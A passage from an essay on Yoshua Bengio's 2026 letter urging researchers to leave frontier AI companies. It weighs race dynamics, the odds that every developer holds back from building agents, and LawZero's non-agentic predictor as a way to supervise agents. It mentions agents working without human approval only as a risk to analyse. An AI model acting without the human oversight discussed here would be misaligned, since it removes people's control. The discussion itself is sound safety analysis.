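Bengio's explanation suggests that people who fear superintelligent agents fear a design that developers could refuse to build. Developers choose to train AI to imitate people and to reward it for results, and nothing in his account makes either method necessary for intelligence. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an October 2026 letter to researchers, he insists that they have a choice. He rejects the arguments that the United States must develop self-improving AI before China does and that each company must do so before its rivals.

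The same letter contains evidence that the choice has mostly been made already. Bengio writes that the heads of the leading companies have often spoken about the risk but haven't done enough to address it, and that government regulation is not on track to arrive in time. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, describing colleagues who were almost resigned to the race. Agents are already on sale, and competition favours companies that let them work without waiting for human approval.

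Nearly every developer would also have to decline to build agents. If ten developers each had a 90 per cent chance of holding back, and decided independently, the chance that all ten would do so would be about 35 per cent. Bengio recalls that in 1946 the United States offered to place atomic weapons under international control, and that the plan collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the arms race first.

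Both views allow for a non-agentic superintelligence, but that possibility gives little protection while companies keep building agents. Governments that banned advanced agents today would give up most of what those agents could do for science and medicine. If a predictor could supply much of the same benefit, governments would give up less, and an agreement to ban agents would be easier to reach. Even without an agreement, the predictor could help supervise agents.

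Both uses require a working predictor, but LawZero has so far published only a design for one. If Christiano is right about the next three years, the predictor may come too late. Bengio writes that LawZero and similar groups lack time and people. Christiano wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Such a pause would also give groups like LawZero more time.
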